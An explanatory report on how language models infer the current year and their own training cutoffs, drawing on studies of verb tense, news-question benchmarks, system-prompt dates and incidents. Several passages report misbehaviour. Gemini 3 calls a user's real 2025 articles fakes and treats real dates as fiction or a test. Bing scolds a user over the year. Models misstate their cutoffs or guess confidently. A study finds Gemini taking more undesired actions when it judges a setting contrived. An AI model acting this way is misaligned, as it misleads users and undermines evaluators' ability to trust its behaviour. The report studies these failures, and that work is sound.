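Prompting can change a model's associative year, but the model's size does not reliably predict whether it will. The associative year changed more than half the time in the largest Qwen model, but almost never in the 4B and 9B versions. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 2B, the associative year followed the prompt more often than the declarative year did.

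Some of the low declarative scores may come from the scoring method. For example, a model might be told that the year is 1950. If it answers 1950 to nine prompts but starts its story in 2024 on the tenth, its average answer is 1957, and 1950 is scored as a miss. A low score for Gemma 3 27B therefore doesn't show that it would get the year wrong when asked directly.

The associative scores are also a weaker guide to everyday use than they seem. A deployed chatbot needs to move its assumed year forward by one or two years, but nearly all the targets were decades or centuries away. The associative year of the prompted OLMo 2 1B models always fell between 2019 and 2030, so they missed the 339 of 351 targets outside that range. When the prompt gave 2029, the associative year was also 2029. A separate score for the few years after the cutoff would be more useful to developers than the overall percentage.

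Besides prompting, the researchers tried fine-tuning on the data with shifted years. They also tried weight editing, which directly changes selected weights to alter particular associations, and used one kind of edit for the declarative year and another for the associative year. These are the results for OLMo 2 1B.

| Target year | Shifted fine-tuning: declarative / associative | Edit aimed at declarative year: declarative / associative | Edit aimed at associative year: declarative / associative |
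|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

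Shifted fine-tuning moved the associative year forward by up to about three decades, but never to a year before 2020. The pre-training data may explain the difference. It contains a vast number of sentences that put 1995 in the past tense, and a much smaller set of fine-tuning examples would have to outweigh them. There is less to outweigh for a year like 2035, because few sentences in the data mention it in any tense.

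The forward moves are less complete than they look in the table. The researchers scored how well the tenses fitted the target across all years from 1900 to 2250, with zero as a perfect fit. A model that gave past and future equal odds for every year would score about 0.69. The models shifted to 2041 and 2058 did worse, scoring 1.24 and 1.52. They switched tense near the right year but must have given high probability to the wrong tense for many other years.

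The edits aimed at the associative year did much better on this score, with 0.10 or less for every target. They also carried over from the openings used to make them, such as "In 1990 she", to tests with "there". But the declarative year stayed at 2022 or 2023. The researchers applied the two kinds of edit separately, so a model with both might have the right year on both measures.

To explain why tense resists prompting, van Adrichem and colleagues cite *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026), which derives how models represent months and years from how often words appear together. The pattern for months largely survives even when every sentence that mentions two months is removed. This suggests that many overlapping associations hold such patterns in place, but Karkada and colleagues did not study whether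 a prompt can override them.

### Facts point to yet another year

A chatbot's assumed date shows in both its verb tenses and the facts it chooses, and the facts matter more to most users. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked the OLMo 2 models about 18 things that change regularly, such as the latest host of the Winter Olympics or the most recent British prime minister, with three wordings for each. A model that names PyeongChang as the latest host is answering as if the year were between 2018 and 2021.

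The base models gave the answer that was correct at their cutoff only 4 percent of the time. In 81 percent of cases they gave a real but older answer that was already out of date at the cutoff. The fine-tuned models declined to answer 54 percent of the time, and the answers they did give were closer to the cutoff. No model's answers consistently matched one year. The same models put the boundary between past and future at 2023 or 2024, so a model that places the present in a fairly recent year may still give older facts.

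Tense also failed as a clue when the prompt named an event instead of a year. The models still favoured the past tense after "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", even though the event was set for 2028. Text about a named event is mostly in the past tense, and the models evidently didn't work out the date first.

Most of this detailed work concerns two small open models. Outsiders cannot run the internal tests on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini because their weights are not public, but they can ask what year it is. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, an informal test of ten models from around March 2026, five answered 2024, three answered 2026 and two answered 2025.

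*Set the Clock*, an earlier study by Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), suggests that the year a model's facts reflect is easier to change than the year its verb tenses imply. The researchers collected about 20,000 questions whose answers had changed at least five times or so since 2000, and asked models these questions without mentioning a date. The answers of Llama 2, a 2023 model with a cutoff of September 2022, best matched the facts of 2019.

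Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 on 5,000 questions, each paired with its answer for a chosen year. They picked questions to which the model already sometimes gave that answer, so that training would mainly change which stored facts it used. On new questions that also gave no date, the model's score for 2022 rose by up to 62 percent. Fine-tuning towards 2010 raised the score for that year to as much as 2.8 times its original level.

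## Does a model know where its own knowledge ends?

Someone who doubts a chatbot's figures might ask it for its training cutoff. A model has no list of its training documents, so it generates that date like any other figure, from patterns in its training text or from a line in the system prompt. Researchers compared the cutoffs stated by 23 models with those published by their developers. Seventeen models gave an earlier date, nine of them by a year or more.

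### Several dates share one name

People use "the cutoff" for at least four different dates. The first is the date the developer publishes, and the second is the date of the newest document in the pre-training data. The third is the date up to which the data covers events densely enough for the model to answer well, which is usually earlier. The fourth is the date of the newest post-training examples, which may come from months after the pre-training data ends and can mention later events.

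Anthropic publishes two dates, which separates some of these. Anthropic (2026) also describes on its Transparency Hub how recent the public web text in each model's training data is. The last column below comes from the Hub for Sonnet 4 and from Anthropic's help page for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6.

| Model | Knowledge reliable to | Public web text to | Training data to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | March 2025 | March 2025 |
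| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | July 2025 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | May 2025 | May 2025 | August 2025 |

The gap between a model's reliable date and the end of its training data seems to have different causes in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's training data includes six months of web text from after its reliable date, so the model probably saw some pages about those months, but too few to learn about them reliably. Haiku 4.5's web text stops at its reliable date, while its other data continues for five more months. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* lists private data from other companies and work by paid contractors among the model's other sources. Developers typically use contractors' work in post-training, which adds few facts.

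A system prompt can also give a chatbot information about events after all of these dates. Willison (2026) published part of the system prompt for Claude Opus 5, whose reliable date is May 2026. The prompt states that Anthropic suspended access to two other models that June and restored it in July, and that Claude Opus 5 knows of these events "only from this notice". A user who asked about the suspension and got a correct answer might wrongly conclude that the training data ran into the summer.

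### Why the last months are thin

As Crane and colleagues noted, books and academic papers about an event come well after the first press reports. Articles on other subjects mention it in passing for years. A developer who collects training data in June gets almost everything that people will ever write about an event from ten years ago, but only the first reports of an event from May.

The table below uses invented numbers. In this example, people write 400 documents about each month's events during that month and 100 more in each of the next twelve months, and the training data ends with June 2026.

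| Month of the events | Documents from that month | Later documents, up to June 2026 | Total in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 400 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| December 2025 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| March 2026 | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| May 2026 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| June 2026 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

There are a quarter as many documents about June 2026 as about June 2025, although just as much happened. If a model needed about 1,000 documents on a month to answer questions about it well, it could do so only through December 2025, six months before its newest document. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* warns users that a model's knowledge is thin on anything "rare, recent, or niche".

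A model can also name too early a cutoff date if its answer reflects how much text it was trained on about each period, because the training data contains little about the last few months before the cutoff. The data also contains almost nothing about the model itself, which did not exist when people wrote those pages, but it contains many statements about the cutoffs of older chatbots. Unless the developer supplies the right date in post-training or in the system prompt, one of those older dates may well be the most likely answer.

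### Old copies in new data

Even the newest training data contains a lot of old text. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) measured how this old text affected open models of the time. The paper defined a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that best matches what the model has learned.

To find it, they collected the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia articles in monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023, and calculated how well each model predicted the opening of every version. Their measure was perplexity, which for a text of *n* tokens is

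perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *P*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. For each month, Cheng and colleagues discarded the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of the perplexity values and averaged the rest. They took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff. Larger and smaller versions of the same model had the same effective cutoff.

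Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, three models trained on a public dataset called the Pile, were clearly best at predicting Wikipedia articles as they stood in March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best predicted the articles as they stood in mid-2019. Someone who relied on the 2023 date would have expected the model's knowledge to be almost four years newer than most of it was.

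Cheng and colleagues then searched the training data and found two reasons. One is that new crawls of the web pick up many old pages. Developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies a large part of the public web. A crawl from 2023 contains versions of Wikipedia articles from as far back as 2016, often on other websites. More than 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023.

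The other reason is that developers try to remove duplicates but miss many of them. Two copies of an article may differ only in spacing or citation numbers, and the filtering software keeps both. The developers of one Falcon model excluded Wikipedia's own site, but enough copies of its articles remained elsewhere that the model best matched versions from around January 2020.

Removing duplicates more thoroughly would not necessarily make a model more current. The creators of the Pile deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a version of Pythia trained without the duplicates, the sharp minimum disappeared and the effective cutoff moved to an earlier date, because the repeated copies had outweighed the older ones. A developer could similarly strengthen a model's knowledge of recent months by repeating recent text in its training data.

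The method worked better for *New York Times* articles, which rarely change after publication. On these articles, the models' perplexity rose in early 2020, when their web data ended. So one model can have different effective cutoffs for news and for pages that people keep editing. Tax thresholds appear on pages of the second kind, so a model trained on the latest budget speech may still give the threshold from several years before.

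This older method did much worse than verb tense in van Adrichem and colleagues' comparison. Part of its apparent error may be a real gap between the date of the most common versions, which the method finds, and the date of the newest text.

### Finding the boundary with news questions

Cheng and colleagues needed the probabilities that a model assigns to a given text, which most companies do not reveal. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) designed a test, *LLMLagBench*, that uses only a model's answers. They had a language model write some 8,400 candidate questions from about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, then selected 1,713 by hand, or about seven for each week. Each question is about something nobody could reliably have known beforehand, such as the date of an actor's death.

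The model was instructed to give a short answer without speculation, or to reply "I don't know". A second language model compared each answer with the correct one and gave it 0, 1 or 2 points. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human judges.

An algorithm then looked for dates at which the average score suddenly changed. It places breaks in the series of scores so as to minimise

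(sum of the costs of all segments) + *β* × (number of breaks)

In a common version, a segment's cost is the sum of the squared differences between its scores and their average. The penalty *β* stops the algorithm from adding breaks for every small fluctuation. For example, the scores 2, 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, in date order, have an average of 1 and a cost of 8 without a break. A break in the middle gives averages of 1.8 and 0.2 and reduces the total cost to 1.6, so the algorithm accepts the break if the penalty is less than 6.4.

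Pęzik and colleagues tested 35 models and found at least one boundary in all but the weakest. They also asked each model for its cutoff. The table shows six of the models, all released in 2024 or 2025.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Boundaries found | Questions declined after the last boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
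| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | December 2023 | March 2023 | 81% |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |

Among the 23 models with a published date, the last boundary came before that date for 17, in the same month for three and after it for three. Thin coverage would produce this pattern. The gap was one month for Claude Sonnet 4 and ten months for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

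The models' own answers about their cutoffs were even less accurate. Of the 23 models, six repeated the developer's date and 17 gave an earlier one. Grok-4 put its cutoff in autumn 2023 but averaged about 1.7 out of 2 points on news from 2021 until late 2024. Claude 3 Opus gave 2021 but answered questions about events up to August 2023.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is the most worrying case. It gave September 2021 as its cutoff but declined only 6 percent of the questions about events up to September 2023. On later events, its average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19, yet it still attempted about two thirds of the questions. A user who believed its stated cutoff would expect it to decline any question about 2024.

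September 2021 is also the published cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the family of models behind the original ChatGPT. Four other models in the test gave September or October 2021 as their only answer, although their knowledge extended past those dates, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave September 2021 as one of two answers. Many early ChatGPT replies on the web mention this date, so the newer models may be repeating it.

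Some of the detected boundaries need a different explanation from the one Pęzik and colleagues propose. They suggest that an early boundary, such as Claude Sonnet 4's in February 2023, marks the end of one phase of training. But 11 models from nine developers have a boundary on 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine developers are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same fortnight. The models may share a source of web data that has less material from that point on, or the questions may become harder there.

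Guessing also adds some noise. A model has an even chance of correctly guessing which of two tennis players won a semi-final. The effect was small in the one model Pęzik and colleagues examined for it, which got full marks on only 20 of 252 questions about events after its knowledge boundary.

A larger problem is that a model can score zero by declining to answer, even if its weights contain the answer. GPT-4o declined 99 percent of the questions about the period after its boundary. The benchmark can't distinguish a model that never learned about November 2023 from one that has learned to decline questions about it.

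### One line in the system prompt

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two with the same version of GPT-4o in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. They were concerned with tests that ask a model to "predict" events after its cutoff, because such a test is worthless if the model has already read about the outcome.

Researchers asked GPT-4o when US president Joe Biden met Chinese president Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting, which fits its published knowledge cutoff of October 2023. The researchers then added a system prompt stating that its cutoff was November 2023 and asked again. GPT-4o correctly replied that the two had met on 15 November at a summit in San Francisco. The governments had announced the meeting only on 8 November, after the published cutoff.

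One line of text changed which events the model would answer questions about, without changing its weights. It is less certain that the model had learned about the meeting. Paleka and colleagues point out that newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October, so GPT-4o may have guessed the most likely date. A better test than this single question would repeat the comparison with many unexpected events, such as the deaths and accidents in *LLMLagBench*.

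Either explanation is a reason not to correct a model's stated cutoff by hand. If GPT-4o had learned about the meeting, the original date kept it from giving a correct answer. If it had not, the later date led it to state a guess as fact instead of replying honestly, and its next guess might be wrong. GPT-4o's caution also depended on the type of question, since it readily gave Lopez-Lira and colleagues share index levels for days after its cutoff.

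Paleka and colleagues advise researchers to allow a few months after a published cutoff before treating an event as unknown to a model. They see the release date as the only firm limit, though a developer may add later facts through the system prompt.

### What a stated cutoff is worth

A user can reasonably treat the date a model gives as a rough lower limit on its newest training data. None of the 23 models gave a date later than its published cutoff, so if a chatbot gives April 2024, its data probably extends at least that far and may extend further. Asking whether the model is sure doesn't help, because the second answer comes from the same source as the first.

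A model's information may also be incomplete for the months before its cutoff date. All four Llama models in *LLMLagBench* correctly gave the cutoff date Meta had published, but their answers started getting worse for events three to nine months before it.

The developer's documentation is a better source, particularly if it gives a date for reliable knowledge, but it still calls for some caution. Anthropic gives two identical dates for Claude Fable 5.1, which would leave people almost no time to write about June 2026 online. Unless Anthropic added extra material on recent events, the model's knowledge of the last few months is probably thinner than the matching dates suggest.

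Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic has since retired, gave April 2024 as its own knowledge cutoff, but its accuracy on news questions didn't collapse until the questions reached events from December 2024. Anthropic considered its knowledge reliable to January 2025, ended its training data in March 2025, and released it that May. A user who trusted the model's own date in June 2025 might have dismissed a correct answer about a law passed in autumn 2024 as impossible. A user asking about a law passed in April 2025 would have had to look up the published dates to be certain that it wasn't in the training data.

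## What does a model do when it must guess today's date, or is told it?

People start using a model months after its training cutoff and may continue for years. A model without a clock should therefore guess a date well after its cutoff, but chatbots have often given the cutoff year instead. When told the real date, some have treated it as an error, fiction or a test. Even a model that repeats the date correctly may still answer with older facts.

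### The best guess without a clock

The date of use is the sum of three parts:

date of use = training cutoff + months until release + time in service so far

Suppose a model's training data ends in January 2025, its developer releases it ten months later, and people use it evenly over the next twelve months. Its conversations then run from November 2025 to November 2026, with a midpoint of May 2026. A model that always guessed May 2026 would be off by three months on average and never by more than six. A model that assumed it was still January 2025 would be off by 16 months on average and by at least ten. Only a guess before the cutoff, or from late 2027 onwards, would be further off on average.

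The answer is even clearer if the user only wants the year. Ten of the twelve months of use fall in 2026 and two in 2025, so 2026 has a five-in-six chance of being right.

A model can't determine its own release date from its training data, but it can use older models to estimate the delay between the end of that data and its release. The dates for Claude 3 Opus, Command A and Claude Sonnet 4 in the table below come from Pęzik and colleagues.

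| Model | Published cutoff | Release | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | March 2024 | 7 months |
| Command A (Cohere) | July 2024 | March 2025 | 8 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | November 2025 | 10 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | May 2026 | November 2026 | 6 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2 to 3 months |

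On average, a model is released about six months after its training cutoff. If its use is then spread evenly over a year, the best guess for today's date is about a year after the cutoff.

The longer a model stays in use, the later its best guess of the date should be, and the less certain. If people used the model in the example evenly for three years, the midpoint would move to May 2027, the average error would grow from three months to nine, and no single year would have more than a one-in-three chance of being the current one. In practice, use tends to fall as newer models appear. If it halved every eight months, half of all conversations would take place before July 2026, but a quarter would still take place after March 2027.

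The calculation also depends on the right cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 gave its cutoff as April 2024. Adding its four-month delay and half a year of service to that date gives February 2025, three months before the model was released.

A model can use clues in the conversation to correct such errors. If a user mentions something that happened on 1 August 2026, the model in the example can rule out its first nine months of service, and the midpoint of the remaining period is mid-September 2026.

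### Chatbots that got the year wrong in public

Chatbots were already getting the date wrong in February 2023. That month, a user asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot where to see the second *Avatar* film, which had opened in December 2022. The chatbot replied that the film wasn't out yet, insisted that the year was 2022 and scolded the user for disagreeing.

In May 2025, a Reddit user asked Google Search whether it was 2025. AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, gave the correct day and month but said the year was 2024. Android Authority's *Don't Google "Is it 2025?" unless you want to laugh* (2025) reproduced the error on 28 May. A blind guess would get both the day and month right only about once in 365 tries, so the system probably had access to the date and still got the year wrong.

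When Android Authority asked "What year is it?" instead, Google showed a plain "2025" without an AI Overview. Google announced a fix on 30 May, but TechRadar's *Google AI Overview thinks it's still 2024, sometimes* (2025) found that the wrong answer still appeared occasionally. The correct answers cited "the provided information", so TechRadar suspected that Google had patched this one question by hand.

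In the best-known case, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had early access to Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. The model insisted that it was still 2024, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results from 2025, Gemini 3 replied that they were AI-generated fakes and listed the details that supposedly proved it.

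*Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, includes Karpathy's own explanation. Karpathy thought the test version had an outdated system prompt, and later noticed that the Google Search tool was off. With the tool on, the model searched the web, accepted the date and apologised.

Gemini 3 rejected material that a user supplied and accepted similar material from a search tool. That is understandable, since users can paste fabricated articles and the weights contain no record of 2025 to check them against. But the outdated system prompt may also have made the real date seem less likely from the start, and Karpathy's account doesn't separate the two causes.

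### Why a real date can look false

Almost every page in a model's training data that describes a date after the training cutoff is a forecast, a plan, fiction or a mistake. Developers also train and test models in invented situations, which can have invented dates. A model that relies on these patterns may associate a date after its cutoff with a story or a test, even though it should expect such dates because models are normally used after their cutoff.

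A starting assumption like this can outweigh good evidence. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability,

odds after the evidence = odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is if the date is real

Suppose Karpathy's articles were 20 times more likely to appear if it was November 2025 than if somebody was playing a trick. A model that initially gave the real date a 1 percent chance should raise that to about 17 percent, and would still conclude that the articles were probably fake. A model that started at 95 percent should rise to 99.7 percent. So the fault can lie in the starting assumption, even if the model weighs the evidence sensibly.

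Gemini 3's reasoning shows these interpretations. The model writes out its reasoning before it replies, and Google shows users a summary. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes examples from Alice Blair, who used the model to edit a non-fiction newsletter about AI. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025. In its reasoning, the model treated this as "a purely fictional scenario" and described GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, as something it couldn't verify. Its reply offered ordinary edits and gave no sign that it had treated the newsletter as fiction.

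Blair also asked the model how likely it was to be in a simulated environment, and it often gave a probability above 99 percent. During a casual coding task, it put the chance that it was being evaluated at between 10 and 65 percent. Blair suspects that Google trained Gemini 3 on so many evaluations that it came to treat almost anything as one.

For months, Gemini 3 Pro continued to treat the current date as possibly unreal. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes the model's reasoning on everyday questions asked around 12 February 2026. For a question about who led the US Department of War, the search results had 2026 dates and mentioned a second Trump term, and the reasoning suggested that they might be satire or come from an alternate reality. For a question about the year's most surprising events, the reasoning listed a wrong system clock, a request for predictions and a special testing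 mode as possible explanations. For a third question, it treated the date in the prompt as evidence of a test.

The author reports that the replies were nearly always reasonable in the end, but they took extra time and text. Neither Blair nor this author counted how often the model doubted the date, and people tend to publish the strangest examples. The doubts can still affect the result. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes asking it to convert a website to another format. It offered to add references about a war, but the links did not exist. When the user asked why, the model replied that it had assumed 2026 was in the future. Google's ordinary Gemini chatbot found working links.

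*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) provides a more systematic count, though not of reactions to dates. The researchers ran several current models in simulated computer environments and searched their reasoning for any mention that internet services, such as the code-sharing site GitHub, might be simulated. Most models raised the possibility in more than half their runs. In every model except GPT-6 Astra, statements that the services were real outnumbered statements that they were simulated, and the two often appeared in the same run.

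The suspicion was correct there because the environments were simulated. The count shows how readily current models raise the question, but not whether a surprising date prompts them to. To find out, researchers could give a model the same task with dates before and after its training cutoff and compare its reasoning.

A model that mistakes real use for a test may also act differently. Google DeepMind's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* found that Gemini sometimes took more undesired actions when its reasoning described a setting as contrived. It typically treated such a setting as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation without consequences. If an unfamiliar date led a model to the same conclusion while it was managing someone's files, any undesired actions would affect those files.

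### How the date gets into the prompt

The system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude apps include the current date. Those for its 2025 models also tell the model to answer as a well-informed person from the month of its cutoff would if they were talking to someone on that date.

Open models come with a chat template, code that combines the system prompt and the user's messages into the text the model processes. Zahran and colleagues examined the templates of six open models from 2024 and 2025, including Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. All six insert a fixed knowledge cutoff, such as June 2024 for gpt-oss-20b, followed by the current date.

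Five of the six templates take the date from the computer's clock. Llama 3.1's template uses 26 July 2024 unless the developer's software supplies another date. A business that overlooked this setting would still be telling the model in December 2026 that it was July 2024. The error is easy to miss because the date is plausible, about seven months after the model's cutoff.

The templates for IBM's Granite and for Mistral Small put the date in a default system prompt, so a developer who replaces that prompt with their own also removes the date and gets no warning.

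Customers who use a model through a company's servers can't see whether the company adds a date to the prompt. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 gave the correct date even though the study's prompt didn't contain it. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested newer models through a reseller. GPT-5.5 gave the correct date in all seven attempts, while GPT-6 did not have the date.

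A correct date can become wrong during a conversation. If the software gives the model the date only once, a chat that starts at 23:50 on 5 December will have the wrong date ten minutes later, and the model will take "tomorrow" to mean 6 December, which has already begun. A user who reopens the chat a week later may still get answers based on 5 December.

Time zones cause the same one-day error. In December, if a server uses Coordinated Universal Time, its date will be a day behind for the first 13 hours of each day in Auckland and a day ahead for the last eight hours of each day in Los Angeles. Adding a local timestamp to each message would prevent both errors if the model used the newest one.

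### Small changes on questions that have nothing to do with time

A date in the prompt can change a model's answers even when the date is irrelevant to the question. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave nine open models from 2024 and 2025 the same tests under every date in 2024, changing only the date. The tests covered general knowledge, mathematics, programming and translation. On school mathematics problems, gpt-oss-120b scored 14 percentage points higher on its best date than on its worst. The largest gap on multiple-choice questions was 6 points, also for gpt-oss-120b, and the average across all models was 2.5 points.

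These figures compare the best and worst of about 365 results, so they exaggerate the difference between two ordinary days. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of that many results are about six standard deviations apart. A 14-point gap then implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, and two randomly chosen days would differ by just under 3 points on average.

Zahran and colleagues measured the effect of changing one plausible date to another, using six models and four tests. The change typically moved a score by only 2.3 points, but 6.6 percent of the questions switched between right and wrong. Most of these switches cancelled out, so the score understates how many answers depend on the date.

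Neither group found a date that was good for every model. In the tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, a given date moved the scores of two models in the same direction 51 percent of the time, about as often as expected by chance. With Llama 3.1 8B, six different wordings of the system prompt caused as much variation as the dates did. The models seem to react to almost any change in the prompt, so the 14-point result is weak evidence about whether they understand what the date means.

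Very implausible dates had a clearer effect on two small Llama models. Zahran and colleagues searched for dates in any year that would disrupt the models' output. Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.5 points lower on a general-knowledge test when given a date in 3846. Llama 3.2 3B scored about 20 points lower on two tests with dates in 1941 and 1963. It often refused to answer, and sometimes disputed the date.

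The year alone did not cause the losses. With the day fixed at 14 July, no year from 1 to 9999 lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by more than 5.2 points on either of two tests. The other four models had no statistically significant losses. Therefore, only certain wrong dates can trigger refusals, and only in some models.

### When the model knows the new fact but gives the old one

On questions that do depend on the time, telling a model the date can help only if it has learned the right fact. This may explain a result by Wallat and colleagues (2026), who tested models on facts that had changed in 2025. According to Phan and Nguyen's summary, telling the models both the date and their cutoff brought mostly small gains.

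Giving a model the date can help more when its weights contain both the old fact and the new one. Phan and Nguyen also cite work by Hossain and colleagues (2026) on who held various official positions. Four base models sometimes favoured an earlier holder even though they had learned about the later one. Adding one line with the date corrected 61 to 81 percent of these cases.

Phan and Nguyen studied a much larger change, Vietnam's reform of 1 July 2025, which merged 63 provinces into 34, abolished districts and redrew almost all wards, the smallest administrative units. They asked 67 models which province various old wards belonged to. At least 20 models had learned about the reform, meaning that they got at least half of the answers right when the question mentioned it. When the question mentioned neither the reform nor a date, 14 of these 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11 percent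 of their answers.

They then asked about 80 wards whose province had disappeared in a merger, and varied where the date appeared. The table gives the share of answers that named only the old province. A user would have no reason to doubt these answers.

| Where the date appeared | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 78–100% | 78–100% |
| "Today is …" in the system prompt | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi-K3, 29–49% for GPT-6-Luna and Muse-Glimmer |
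| "As of …" in the question | 10–86% for seven of eight models | 0% for seven of eight models |

Putting the date in the system prompt, the usual place, was less effective than putting it in the question. For GPT-6 without reasoning, the share of outdated answers was 74 percentage points lower with "as of" in the question than with "today is" in the system prompt. Those two prompts also differed in wording, but moving the same "today is" sentence into the question still helped six of the eight models.

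Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt may only establish when the conversation takes place, while a date in the question may limit what the question is about. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar split in a small model, which usually stated the year given in the prompt but kept its old verb tenses.

When the system prompt included the date, two of the newest models did better if they used reasoning. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province first in 90 percent of its answers. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always named both provinces but put the old one first, so software that kept only the first name would still record an outdated address.

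Putting the date in the system prompt can work well in some models. The chat template for Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta, supplies both the cutoff and the date. On a related set of questions, the model gave only the new province in 55 percent of its answers with the template's date and 9 percent without it. With a date from before the reform, it gave only the old province in 99 percent of its answers.

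Letting a model look up the date helped less. Phan and Nguyen gave six models a tool that returned the date but didn't tell them to use it. With reasoning off, five never called the tool. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29 percent of the questions and still gave the old province every time. When the date was already in the conversation, as a tool result or in an earlier message, 69 to 99 percent of the answers were still outdated.

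Some of the old answers may be reasonable, because the question named a district that no longer exists. To check this, the researchers asked about wards by their new names, without a district. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then gave the new province first in 85 to 93 percent of answers, so they had probably been answering the earlier question as worded. But when a ward's new name had also existed before the reform, DeepSeek's model still gave the old province 82 percent of the time.

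Phan and Nguyen ran most of these comparisons once, on one reform in one language, and designed the date-placement tests after seeing their first results. They suggest that services handling addresses put an as-of date in the question. Such services would also need to check facts that have not changed, because adding a date can lead a model to report changes that did not happen. With a date in the question, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 placed some wards in a neighbouring province although the wards' own province had stayed the same, and the models' accuracy on those wards fell by 18 to 21 points.

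## What would an honest answer be, and why do models often not give it?

A chatbot without live data can still answer honestly by saying that it can't access current data or by giving an old value with its date. Models often do neither, probably partly because developers mostly grade them in ways that reward a lucky guess over an admission of ignorance. Models may already have the information that a question needs outside data, because researchers can detect it inside several small models before the reply begins.

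### A standard for honest answers

For questions whose answers change substantially with time, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts a reply as abstention if it states that the model has no access to current information, or if it gives an approximate answer and warns about the model's cutoff or the limits of its knowledge. A reply that gives a figure without such a warning does not count as abstention.

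The table applies this standard to three hypothetical replies to someone who asks for a share price in December 2026. The share stood at about $152 when the model's training data ended in May.

| Reply | Meets the standard? |
|---|---|
| "The share is trading at $152." | No |
| "It's about $152, but my information may be out of date." | Yes |
| "It was about $152 at the end of May 2026, where my data ends. Your broker or the exchange's website will show today's price." | Yes |

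A vague warning that a price may be out of date and a reply that gives the price with its date are both honest, but the reply with the date is far more useful. If the share has an annual volatility of 40 percent, a price of $152 from six months ago would now be between about $115 and $202 two times out of three. If the price were three years old, the range would be $76 to $304. Someone who gets only the vague warning can't tell which range applies. They still need today's price, so a useful reply also includes where to find it.

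Kirichenko and colleagues quote a good reply from Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model from 2024. When they asked for a television series' current audience score on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, it gave September 2023 as its last update, stated that it had no internet access and directed the user to the series' page on the site. Asked about the latest president to lose a re-election bid, OLMo 7B, a weaker model, named "President Hillary Clinton", who never held the office.

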